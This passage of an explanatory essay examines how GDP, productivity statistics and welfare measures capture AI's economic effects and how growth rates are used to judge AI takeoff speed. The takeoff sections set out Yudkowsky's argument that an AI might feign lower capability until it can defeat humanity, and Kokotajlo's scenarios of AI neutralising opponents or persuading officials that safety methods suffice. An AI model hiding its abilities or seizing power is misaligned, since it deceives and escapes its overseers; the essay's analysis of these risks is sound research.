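The quality adjustment could be badly wrong. It equates benchmark performance with value to users, a link that Korinek and McKelvey call uncertain. It follows the cheapest model at each level of performance, although many people still use an expensive model for simple tasks. It also combines production-side costs with sales-side prices, which is only safe if AI companies' profit margins stay stable. If the quality-adjusted price of inference had fallen by 30% in 2025, an unusually fast fall for official statistics, inference output would have grown by 2.42 / 0.70 − 1 = 246% instead of 3,754%.

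Other errors can instead understate the gains from AI. A new, more capable class of model enters the price index only in the month after its launch, so the index misses whatever users gained from its arrival, as with any new good. Brookings adds that software companies often build AI features into existing products without raising the price, and that official price indexes are too coarse to capture the improvement. The same essay also lists costs that GDP leaves out, including greater exposure to cyberattacks and lost income for writers and artists whose work trained the models.

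Korinek, who also works at the Anthropic Institute, and McKelvey are concerned that these errors could distort headline GDP in the future, though they do not claim that the effect is noticeable today. Better computer chips made human workers more productive, so the gains were limited by what those workers could do. If AI replaces the workers instead, that limit disappears, and an error that is now small could become very large. In a policy brief, *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026), they urge statistical agencies to start building satellite accounts before that happens.

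### Productivity so far

If firms were already getting much more output from AI, TFP should be rising in the industries that use it. The joint BEA and BLS growth accounts cover the whole economy through 2024 (BEA, 2026).

| Contribution to US growth, points a year | 1997–2021 | 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Research and development | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Computers and communications equipment | 0.24 | 0.10 |
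| Other capital | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Labour | 0.51 | 1.13 |
| TFP | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Total output growth | 2.28 | 2.68 |

Growth was faster in the later period because people worked more, while TFP growth slowed slightly. Software and research contributed more than before, which is consistent with an effect from AI but could have other causes. The figure for computers is low despite the building boom, which may be because the accounts stop before the huge computer purchases of 2025 and 2026.

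TFP grew faster than the national average in nine of the 11 industries that used AI most, but BEA does not claim that AI was the cause. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) tests the connection by comparing industries before and after 2021. Its main model links heavier use of AI to faster productivity growth, but the result weakens when the model uses a different date for the spread of AI. The data on AI use are also crude. A company that only tested AI counts as a user, and in 2022 about a quarter of companies did not know whether they used it. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (2026), by the same researchers, finds that AI-intensive industries charged lower prices, partly because they spent less on labour and materials.

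Federal Reserve economists judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy: Current Evidence* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that AI's effect on total productivity growth has been small so far, and that the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI spread. Most firms still used AI lightly or not at all. Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their analysis in June 2026, nevertheless think AI will probably have large and lasting effects.

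Two other studies support the view that the gains are still narrow. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, compare industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, but trends in all three groups have stayed fairly steady. American executives surveyed by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) reported larger gains from AI than the gains in measured productivity. The executives may be too optimistic, or sales figures may not yet include improvements that they can already see.

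This evidence is compatible with Korinek and McKelvey's estimates. An industry that makes up less than 1% of GDP can grow very fast while the firms that buy from it are only beginning to change how they work.

### The latest figures, and how far to trust them

The newest official data look stronger. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published in December, reports that output per hour in the nonfarm business sector grew 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the highest rate since 2020. The first estimate, a month earlier, was 3.6%.

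Both numbers are annual rates, meaning the growth that four such quarters in a row would produce. Within the quarter, output per hour rose by 1.2%, not the 0.9% first reported. The revision therefore raised the level of productivity by about 0.3%, the same amount that Furman attributes to the entire data-centre buildout in his model.

Almost all of the revision came from output, and hours worked hardly changed. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, mainly because investment and consumer spending were higher than first estimated. BEA made the change because it had received more complete data, not because anyone had discovered a new effect of AI.

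Longer periods are steadier.

| Growth in US output per hour, nonfarm business | % a year |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026, first estimate | 3.6 |
| Third quarter of 2026, revised | 4.9 |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026, first estimate | 2.1 |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026, revised | 2.4 |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 |
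| Since 1947 | 2.2 |

The new data added 1.3 points to the quarterly rate but only 0.3 points to the rate over four quarters. Productivity has clearly grown faster since 2019 than in the previous business cycle, but its growth rate has only returned to about the average since 1947. Much of the period since 2019 also came before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

Productivity growth in the third quarter also differed widely between parts of the economy. Output per hour fell at an annual rate of 0.5% in manufacturing and rose at a rate of 8.9% in nonfinancial corporations. An analyst could use the first figure to argue that AI had achieved nothing, or the second to argue that an economic explosion had begun.

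The labour share, the part of output that workers receive as pay and benefits, fell to 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the previous four quarters, output per hour rose 2.4%, while hourly compensation, adjusted for consumer prices, rose 0.7%. Nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output rose 18.7%.

The fall in the labour share could reflect automation by AI, greater market power or a temporary jump in profits, and the aggregate figure does not separate these causes. The fall also changes measured TFP growth. In the example that introduced the growth-accounting equation, lowering the labour share from 0.65 to 0.527 and counting all the remaining income as a return to capital reduces TFP growth from 0.95% to 0.58%.

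## Using growth rates to judge the speed of an AI takeoff

Some forecasters expect AI to multiply economic growth several times over, and they use growth rates to define how sudden the change is. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed the best-known definition in 2018. Under his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

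World output, or gross world product (GWP), is the sum of all countries' GDP. It now grows 2.8% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be a more abrupt change than the Industrial Revolution. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined the terms differently in his book *Superintelligence*, where a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a fast one lasts minutes to days.

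Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains why the speed of a takeoff matters for safety. In a slow takeoff, governments see the change coming and researchers can study weaker systems before dangerous ones exist. In a fast takeoff, safety methods have to be ready in advance, and whoever builds the first powerful system may control what follows.

### Why Christiano expected a gradual acceleration

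Christiano reasons that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that is still very valuable. Companies compete to make AI useful, so they are unlikely to miss a huge, easy improvement for long. Economic growth should therefore increase noticeably before it increases enormously.

He also relies on economic history. In *Hyperbolic growth*, he lists how long world output took to double, using estimates by the economist Brad DeLong.

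| Year the doubling ended | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

A fast takeoff requires a doubling that takes less than a quarter as long as the one before, and no doubling in the list took less than a third as long. Doublings have become longer since 1975, so anyone who expects a new acceleration needs a reason other than the trend.

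AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* found two exceptions further back, when world output doubled in some number of years without having doubled earlier in four times as many. Output doubled in the 6,000 years before 4000 BC, which would have taken about 45,000 years at the preceding era's pace. It doubled again in the 1,000 years after 4000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years.

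Both cases fall in the period when farming began and spread. Estimates for prehistory are mostly population guesses multiplied by an assumed income, so better data could eliminate either case. Still, a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would probably have a precedent.

### Working through the doublings

Christiano later tested his definition with some simple arithmetic, in a comment on the LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so that

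total output = human output + AI output

and AI output triples every year. The table adds the assumption that human output grows by 3% a year.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the year, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 1 | 90 | |
| 1 | 92 | 4 | 95 | 6 |
| 2 | 94 | 11 | 105 | 10 |
| 3 | 97 | 32 | 129 | 23 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 197 | 52 |
| 5 | 103 | 291 | 394 | 100 |

The first one-year doubling starts in year 4, when AI output has nearly caught up with human output. Total output rises by 119% over the four years before that, so a four-year doubling comes first and the takeoff is slow.

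This result is close to the boundary between a slow and a fast takeoff. If human output did not grow, the economy would grow by 98% in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would be fast. With human growth of 3% a year, the boundary lies at AI growth of about 3.2-fold a year. If AI output quadrupled every year, the economy would grow by 67% over those four years, and if AI output rose tenfold every year, by only 26%.

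Christiano originally gave fast takeoff a 30% chance. In the comment he raised this to 40–50%, but put most of that probability on outcomes close to the boundary. He gave less than 10% to the much more abrupt scenarios that some of his critics expect.

The answer also depends on how one measures AI output. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the value of American AI computing rose 2.4-fold in 2025, which is on the slow side of the boundary, while its quality-adjusted output rose about 24-fold, which is far on the fast side. If AI were a perfect substitute for people, a unit of AI work would sell for about as much as the same work done by a person, and the two figures would agree. They differ because AI is not yet a perfect substitute. Christiano expected some measures of output to show a fast takeoff and others a slow one.

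He expected a slower takeoff than the simple model implies, partly because of complementarity, which means that people and AI produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone. AI then raises output before it can do whole jobs, which spreads the acceleration over more years. Another commenter replied that complementarity is negligible, because if a process has to wait for a person at any step, speeding up the other steps helps little, and most of the gain comes once no step needs a person. How much complementarity a forecast assumes largely determines which side of the boundary it falls on.

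Christiano also suggested watching AI revenue. If it reached tens of trillions of dollars before AI transformed the economy, he thought a slow takeoff was very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the outcome would depend on how people valued speculative investment in AI. Korinek and McKelvey put the GDP of the American AI industry at about $250 billion in 2025, still far below tens of trillions.

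### Late deployment

A technology shows up in GDP when people use it, which may be years after its invention. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, thinks this delay could outlast the whole takeoff. He expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless its makers solve very hard safety problems, and in a 2021 discussion with Christiano he expected growth of about 5% a year to continue until the world ended abruptly.

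One of his reasons is regulation. AI may be able to drive cars well before it becomes dangerous, but governments must approve self-driving cars, which can take years. An AI that seizes power does not need their approval. The LessWrong post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* applies the same reasoning to housing and medicine. It adds that rules against AI in those industries probably wouldn't stop people from using it for safety research, so very capable AI could be in use without making most people richer.

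Yudkowsky also argues that an AI might hide what it can do. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose IQ is now 200 and doubles every six months. If it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would defeat humanity, its best strategy is to appear less capable for a year. During that year it contributes less to the economy than it could, so growth looks ordinary.

These arguments would apply even if the underlying technology improved smoothly, but Yudkowsky doubts that it will. His main example is human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, but only humans build spaceships. The two lineages separated about seven million years ago, which is 1.4% of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same fraction of the history of AI research, which began in the 1950s, is about one year, too short for a four-year doubling.

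Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a small change could produce a large and sudden gain. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful and would look for such changes early. This seems a good reason to give the comparison with chimpanzees little weight. His argument does not resolve the point about regulation, because a company can make a product useful and still lack permission to sell it.

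The longer growth stays ordinary, the less well regulation explains it. Trammell expects that once robots can do every job better than people, some country will eventually let them. Factories, power plants and robots could then multiply there, regardless of other countries' housing rules. The effect would be visible in world output only once that country's economy made up a large share of it.

### Prices and formulas

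Even after people adopt a technology, the measured growth rate depends on the price index. The apples-and-brass economy from *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* is almost exactly at Christiano's threshold. In the year of the brass revolution, its output more than doubled when measured at old prices or by the Fisher formula, but rose by only 95% when measured along a smooth path and 36% at new prices.

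Wentworth concludes that smooth GDP growth is almost no evidence of whether an AI takeoff will be smooth. This is a sound warning about past data, but it is less convincing as a prediction that growth would stay smooth whatever AI did, because a chained index jumps if people keep spending heavily on the goods that AI makes cheaper.

Sometimes the index is also right, and output does not double. In the earlier example of an economy with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited productivity in a fifth of the economy raised output by at most 56%, even when workers could change industries. For output to double, AI would have to transform at least 29% of that economy, or half if workers could not move. An AI could therefore be far beyond human ability in software and science without causing a one-year doubling. The rest of the economy would contain the "weak links" that Jones and Tonetti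 describe.

A cheap new good, such as the $1,000 longevity pill, causes the opposite problem because the index leaves out what people gain from it. If AI produced mostly such goods, Christiano's four-year doubling might never appear in the statistics, even though people's lives had changed at least as much as that doubling would suggest.

### Losing control before growth accelerates

Even a perfectly measured growth rate could be the wrong thing to watch. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that what matters for safety is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He thinks this could easily happen before world growth speeds up.

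He argues that some AI capabilities accelerate the economy after one delay, and some cause a point of no return after another. Nobody has shown that the two sets of capabilities arrive together or that the delays are equal. Automating a large part of the economy requires AI that costs less than the workers it replaces, but one very capable AI could become the power behind a political faction even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. The delays may also differ because new products need factories, tests and customers, while a coup can be over in weeks.

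Kokotajlo points out that an AI could win without a coup by persuading powerful people that existing safety methods are good enough and that its critics are paranoid. Some respected humans would already believe this. He also lists cases in which no AI acts on its own. Rival governments might keep their best AI secret instead of selling its services, or AI-made propaganda might damage public debate so badly that societies could no longer agree on how to regulate AI.

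He then describes two scenarios in which growth gives the wrong answer about takeoff speed:

- **A gradual takeoff that looks fast.** Useful AI takes several years to spread through the economy. By the time a dangerous system exists, many different companies have powerful AI, smaller accidents have given warning, and the public is alarmed. The dangerous system neutralises its opponents before the older inventions have raised growth. Research then accelerates so much that growth rises from 3% to 300% a year without stopping at 30%.
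- **A sudden takeoff that looks slow.** A government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI with little warning. It costs $10,000 for each hour of thought, so a working year of 2,000 hours costs $20 million and few businesses can use it. It is nevertheless clever enough to neutralise its opponents. Growth accelerates gradually afterwards as costs fall, and output doubles in four years before it doubles in one.

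Kokotajlo would instead call a takeoff slow if there are warnings, a variety of AI systems, public concern, several leading developers and visible upheaval before the point of no return. This definition is much closer to what people concerned with safety want to know, but he admits that it is vague, and two observers could disagree about whether a takeoff met it.

His historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. He thinks it was already very hard by then for other societies to prevent European domination. Yet the Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760, and world growth rose sharply only around 1850.

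According to Christiano's list of doublings, however, growth had already risen while Europeans were conquering their empires. Output took about 600 years to double, then about 200 years to double again by 1765, so average growth rose from roughly 0.12% to 0.35% a year. A careful economist in 1700 with today's data might have noticed something unusual, but nobody had that data, and a rise of less than a quarter of a percentage point would have been a poor guide to who was about to control the Americas. Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on the comparison.

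### Why output is still worth watching

A common reply to Kokotajlo is that every measure is an imperfect guide to the point of no return, and output is at least concrete. Statisticians estimate output from sales, payrolls, tax returns and trade records, so a company cannot inflate it by choosing a flattering benchmark. An economy that doubles in four years also needs far more electricity, machinery and buildings, or a way to produce much more from the same resources, and either would be hard to hide.

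Economic models also predict that widespread automation would noticeably raise growth. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports simulations with a model called GATE. When AI has automated 40% of tasks, world output grows by 12% a year, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century. This version of the model includes several features that slow growth, such as the pessimistic assumption that displaced workers never move to other tasks, but growth still becomes explosive when automation is nearly complete. Trammell and Korinek's (2023) literature review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, similarly finds that automating all production would greatly raise growth even if machines did no research.

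The models assume that AI is in use, so they imply only that ordinary growth would be surprising if AI were already doing 40% of the world's work. Ordinary growth would still be expected if AI could do that work but businesses had not yet adopted it.

Kokotajlo considers the stronger objection that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause a catastrophe, so some acceleration should come first. He replies that speeding up world growth might require AI to automate 30% of human tasks, which could easily include the few needed to seize power. This shows that the catastrophe could come first, but not that it probably would. Christiano still expects growth to accelerate before any catastrophe, partly because companies can release an AI product much faster than they could build a railway.

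Output is also harder to measure than the reply suggests. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) estimates that official figures have understated American growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. The gap could reach 2 points by 2028. A 2-point error would matter little once growth reached 19% a year, but it could hide the start of an acceleration from 3% to 5%.

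### How high growth might go

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found that published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%. Only part of this range comes from disagreement about AI itself. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) describes a survey in which economists and AI experts predicted American growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, even when asked to imagine extremely rapid progress in AI capabilities by 2030. Differences between scenarios explained 5.2% of the variance in forecasts, so respondents disagreed far more about what a given level of AI would do to the economy than about how good AI would become.

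Trammell gives the widest range. If people automate everything, the middle half of his probability distribution for the peak growth rate runs from ten times to a trillion times today's rate. He counts only rates sustained while output grows at least tenfold.

His central case, about a million to ten million times today's growth rate, comes from comparing self-replicating robots with octopuses. If robots could multiply 250,000-fold in a year and the economy invested 30% of its output in making more of them, output would grow by 75,000 times its own size each year, about 2.5 million times today's 3% growth rate. He regards the octopus as a lower limit, partly because each egg must build a whole octopus by itself, while many specialised factories could share the work of building a robot.

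Three uncertainties widen the range. Regulation and slow adoption might hold growth to 30% a year for a few decades. After 25 years at that pace, output would already be about 700 times larger, a greater gap than the one between subsistence and a middle-class life today. Nobody knows whether people that rich would want more of the same goods or a wider variety of new ones, and their choices would change the weights in real GDP. Robots could also compress a thousand years of ordinary progress into ten, but some discoveries may have to wait for earlier ones, however many researchers there are.

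His one-in-three chance that a permanent bottleneck, such as beaches or human company, keeps growth below ten times today's rate is separate from this range. Some of these limits would be strange ones. If governments banned people from renting out beaches or selling their own labour, those things would drop out of GDP and growth would explode, although everyone would be worse off. Trammell combines the two possibilities as follows:

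1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2

If Trammell is right, there is at least an even chance that Christiano's one-year doubling never happens, except perhaps as a brief spike. If machines do all the work, the chance is still at least one in four, because Trammell puts a quarter of his full-automation forecast below ten times today's growth rate, or about 30% a year. At 30%, output takes about two and a half years to double. His odds come from judgment rather than a fitted model, but they show that a test based on a one-year doubling may leave a takeoff unclassified.

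### What a surge would be evidence for

A surge in growth is much more informative than its absence. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI able to do most jobs is two years away. She puts the chance of unusually fast world growth this year at 20% if it is and 2% if it isn't. These numbers are invented, but they reflect the long delays described above. A surge would raise her probability from 50% to 91%, because a surge is ten times as likely if such AI is near. Ordinary growth would lower it only to 45%.

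Kokotajlo argues that people often overstate this inference. People had told him that anyone who gave AI a 50% chance of transforming the world by 2032 should also expect close to a 50% chance of 8% world growth by 2025. World output grew much more slowly than that in 2025. Anyone who accepted the reasoning should now doubt the 2032 date, but those who expected a delay of several years between invention and use have learned little.

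The meaning of a surge depends on what caused it:

| What the statistics show | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| World growth of 10% for one year | A large economic shock | Recovery from a recession, or a boom in building data centres |
| World growth near 20% for several years, across many industries | Widespread use of AI or robots | Few plausible alternatives |
| Fast growth in AI-making industries only | Heavy investment and rising sales of AI | Investors may be too optimistic |
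| Ordinary growth while laboratories report large advances | Little use so far, or severe bottlenecks | Gains from cheap or free goods that the index misses |
| Ordinary growth and no sign of large advances | AI is still far from transforming the economy | Secret development |

A building boom would show up more clearly in world output than in American GDP, because equipment the United States imports counts as output in the countries that make it. The first sign of acceleration might therefore come from making the equipment rather than from what it produces.

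Several years of growth near 20% would not show that people were still in control, either. In Kokotajlo's second scenario, output passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff after the AI has already neutralised its opponents. The test is also inherently late, because nobody can confirm a four-year doubling until the four years are over. In the example with AI output tripling each year, the economy would by then be at the start of its first one-year doubling.

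## Measures to use beside GDP

Real GDP growth is a poor guide to how much people's lives have improved, how much longer they live or what AI can do. Trammell doubts that any one number could replace it and recommends choosing a measure to fit the question. Each alternative also has weaknesses when change is abrupt.

### How much better off people are

People regularly trade money for safety, for example when they buy a safer car or accept lower pay for a less dangerous job. Economists express these choices as the value of a statistical life (VSL). The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to reduce their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million.

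Trammell and Jones use the VSL to measure how fast lives are improving. Let W be the utility a person expects from the rest of life, counting death as zero, and U′ the extra utility from one more dollar of spending. Reducing the risk of death by a small fraction d is worth d × W. Paying v dollars for the reduction costs v × U′. At the highest price the person would accept, the two are equal:

v × U′ = d × W

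The VSL is v/d, so

W = VSL × U′

and therefore

growth of W = growth of VSL + growth of U′

Nobody observes U′, but saving reveals how fast it changes. Someone who saves a dollar at an interest rate i has 1 + i dollars next year. If they discount next year's utility at a rate ρ, called the rate of time preference, they save until

U′ this year = U′ next year × (1 + i) / (1 + ρ)

U′ therefore grows by about ρ − i a year, which gives

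growth of lifetime utility = growth of VSL + ρ − i

The VSL and the interest rate can both be nominal, so the formula needs no deflator. It also includes anything that makes life more worth living, such as new goods, better health, political freedom or a cleaner environment. The Faster, Please! newsletter article *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* quotes the paper's example of Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s. He died of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today, but no amount of money could buy antibiotics then.

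The table shows the results for the United States. Some rows are off by a tenth of a point because of rounding.

| % a year | Growth of VSL | Time preference | Interest rate | Growth of lifetime utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6 | 1 | 1.5 | 10.1 |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2 | 1 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5 | 1 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6 | 1 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4 | 1 | 4.9 | −0.5 |
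| 1940–2024 | 6.0 | 1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

Lifetime utility grew by 6.0 + 1 − 4.7 = 2.3% a year over the whole period, a 6.9-fold increase in 84 years. If the VSL instead rose in proportion to income, the increase would be 5.1-fold. The usual method, which puts real consumption into a fixed utility function, gives only about a doubling.

The growth rates for separate periods are a reason for caution. Lifetime utility rises almost ninefold by 1980 and then falls by about a fifth, during decades that brought the internet, smartphones and longer lives. The fall may come from the data, since the VSL figures for 1940–1980 are Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn's estimates for young men, while the 2024 figure is the $13.7 million that the US Department of Transportation uses for everyone. In an earlier post, *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell doubted that much could be learned from combining the two sources.

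The result is even more sensitive to the interest rate. Trammell and Jones start from the rate on Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the American government, and add one percentage point because investors accept a low return on bills in exchange for safety and convenience. Over 84 years, each additional percentage point divides the result by about 2.3.

| Points added to the Treasury bill rate | Lifetime utility in 2024 (1940 = 1) |
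|---|---|
| 0 | 11.9 |
| 1 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.4 |

These figures assume that the VSL rises in proportion to income. With four points added, the formula implies that lives have become less than half as good since 1940, as Trammell and Jones acknowledge. A one-point change in the rate of time preference, which they assume is 1%, matters just as much. Hardly anyone would accept the bottom row as a description of American history, but ruling it out requires knowledge from outside the formula. According to Faster, Please!, Trammell and Jones call their calculation "just suggestive".

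The value of a statistical life could also have risen for reasons other than better lives. Trammell suggests that people may have become more afraid of death because fewer believe in heaven, or may have come to overestimate the dangers of some jobs.

A sudden change creates two further problems. The first is that interest rates reflect what savers expected. Suppose AI unexpectedly makes everyone richer, so that the VSL doubles and U′ halves within a year. Lifetime utility has not changed, since 2 × 0.5 = 1. But if the interest rate was 5% and ρ is 1%, the formula gives 2 × 1.01 / 1.05 = 1.92, a 92% improvement. Trammell points out that such errors cancel out on average if savers are not systematically wrong, but this does not help with a takeoff that happens only once.

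The second problem is that officials update VSLs from older estimates instead of measuring them again. The Department of Transportation's figure rose from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025 only because officials adjusted it for prices and real income. If a cheap invention greatly improved people's lives without raising their incomes, the official VSL would not reflect the improvement until researchers carried out new studies of what people pay for safety.

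### Adding longer lives to income

A more direct approach is to count extra years of life and put a price on them. Murphy and Topel (2006), in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, start with what a year is worth to the person living it. Their example is a 50-year-old man who earns $60,000 for 2,000 hours of work and has another 2,000 hours of free time, which they value at the same $30 an hour. His income including free time is $120,000. They estimate that he gets another $2.11 of consumer surplus from each of those dollars, so the year is worth

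$120,000 × (1 + 2.11) = $373,000

By this method, the rise in life expectancy between 1900 and 2000 was worth over $1.2 million to the average American alive in 2000. A 30-year-old man gained 11.3 years, worth about $1 million. Readers can check this figure by asking whether they would give up 11 years of life for a million dollars. Gains after 1970 were worth $95 trillion to current and future Americans, or about $3.2 trillion a year from 1970 to 2000.

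Murphy and Topel then add these gains to GDP. They treat a fall in death rates as newly produced "health capital" and count its whole value when the fall occurs, much as a new house counts as investment in the national accounts.

| Yearly average per person, 2004 dollars | 1950s | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 15,856 | 20,343 | 25,342 | 28,381 | 32,057 |
| New health capital | 4,951 | 2,381 | 12,839 | 7,305 | 8,240 |
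| Total | 20,807 | 22,724 | 38,181 | 35,685 | 40,297 |

The 1970s, usually remembered as a poor decade for the economy, produced more new health capital than any of the other four decades, partly because fewer people died of heart disease. The total then fell by 7% in the 1980s because health improved more slowly, although people were richer and lived longer than before.

The longevity pill would make this problem extreme. If everyone took it in one year, the accounts would show an enormous jump in income followed by a collapse, even though people still had their extra years. Anyone using this method for a sudden improvement should therefore also report the level of health, such as life expectancy.

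In 2016, the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow proposed an index that compares levels of welfare across countries. A country's score is the fraction of American consumption at which living as a random resident of the United States would be as attractive as living as a random resident of that country. The index includes consumption, leisure, inequality and life expectancy. France had about two-thirds of American income per person, but about 92% of American welfare on this index.

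With only consumption c and life expectancy e, the index is

ln(index) = (e / e in the US − 1) × u + ln(c / c in the US)

where u is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. Suppose u is 5, and people in some country consume 20% less than Americans but live 82 years instead of 78. The first term is 0.256 and the second is −0.223, so the index is 1.03. The longer lives slightly outweigh the lower consumption.

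The same formula can compare a country with its own past. If a pill raised life expectancy from 80 to 110 years and consumption stayed the same, the index would rise to e^(30/80 × 5) = 6.5 times its old level, whatever the pill cost. The index would remain at that level after sales of the pill stopped.

The index still uses real consumption, so, as Trammell points out, it has the same path dependence as real GDP when preferences are not homothetic. This matters little when comparing two countries in the same year, because they have access to mostly the same goods, but much more when comparing two possible futures with different inventions.

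### What the pill is worth

In the invented economy, 600 people took the pill and each gained thirty healthy years. At $100,000 a year, the total is

600 × 30 × $100,000 = $1.8 billion

This is about nineteen times the economy's yearly output of $95 million. The figure is the same whether the buyers paid $38 million over four years or $0.6 million in one, because it counts years of life instead of sales.

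But the extra years come at the end of life, and most people value a distant year less than the present one. The next table discounts each of the thirty years to the date people take the pill.

| When the extra years begin | No discounting, $m | 3% a year, $m | 7% a year, $m |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | 1,800 | 875 | 378 |
| In 40 years | 1,800 | 361 | 50 |

At a discount rate of 7%, the pill is worth only about half a year's output to people who expect to live another 40 years without it. This is still more than the buyers paid in the expensive version.

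The $100,000 is an invented figure, and low by official standards. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the values that the US health department uses. It puts the value of a statistical life (VSL) at $14.1 million, and a 40-year-old has 40.7 years left on average. Discounted at 3%, those years are equivalent to 23.1 years now, so each is worth 14.1 / 23.1 = $0.611 million. At 7%, they are equivalent to 13.7 years, so each is worth $1.03 million. The value of a year and the discount rate therefore have to come from the same calculation. Thirty years starting 40 years from now are worth $2.2 billion to the 600 people using $611,000 and 3%, or about $510 million using $1.03 million and 7%.

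The thirty years also differ in value. *The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) estimates what Americans would pay for treatments that slow ageing. At age 40, the first extra year of life expectancy is worth $333,900, the tenth $286,300 and the thirtieth $189,600, mainly because later gains lie further in the future. All thirty together are worth roughly $7.8 million per person, including the value of better health in the years before. If people lived longer but their health declined at the usual rate, the thirtieth year would be worth only $74,300.

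These sums apply the VSL well beyond the evidence behind it. The VSL comes from choices about tiny risks, which cost people a small part of their income, and EPA warns that it is not what anyone would pay to prevent a certain death. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of covid-19*, calculates how the value changes for larger risks, using the example of a person with $60,000 of wealth, a VSL of $10 million and a 1% risk of dying this year.

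| Reduction in risk | VSL × reduction | What the person would pay | Payment per statistical life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $990 | $9.9 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $9,200 | $9.2 million |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $48,600 | $4.9 million |

Multiplying the VSL by the largest reduction gives more money than the person has. Even the $48,600 seems implausible to Hammitt, because it would leave the person too little for food and housing. The thirty years have the same problem. If the 600 buyers were the whole population, each would produce about $158,000 a year, and none could pay $3 million for a pill. The $1.8 billion is better understood as a measure of how much the years matter than as a sales forecast.

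A buyer's wealth limits what they can pay for the pill but not what they would demand to give it up. Someone who already had the thirty years might refuse almost any sum. For very large changes, the two amounts can differ so much that an analyst should report both.

Other effects work against the limit on wealth. Murphy and Topel find that falling mortality since 1970 raised the value of further progress by about 18%, because curing cancer is worth more to people who will not die of a heart attack first. They also estimate that the value of a year of life rises by at least 1.33% when income rises by 1%. If AI doubled incomes, a year valued at $100,000 today would be worth about $250,000.

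Coey draws on a related argument by Robert Hall and Charles Jones. As people get richer, additional consumption, such as a third car, adds less and less to their lives, but an extra year of life stays just as valuable. Hall and Jones suggested in 2007 that the best share of American GDP to spend on health could exceed 30% by the middle of the century. The actual share has risen from about 16% to only about 18% since then, perhaps because more spending does not yet buy many more years of life.

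### The physical size of the economy

Energy use is a natural measure of how fast an economy is expanding physically. Trammell recommends it for tracking how quickly humanity uses up the energy and matter within its reach. Joules are the same unit in every year and can be added together without prices, so there is no base year to choose and no path dependence.

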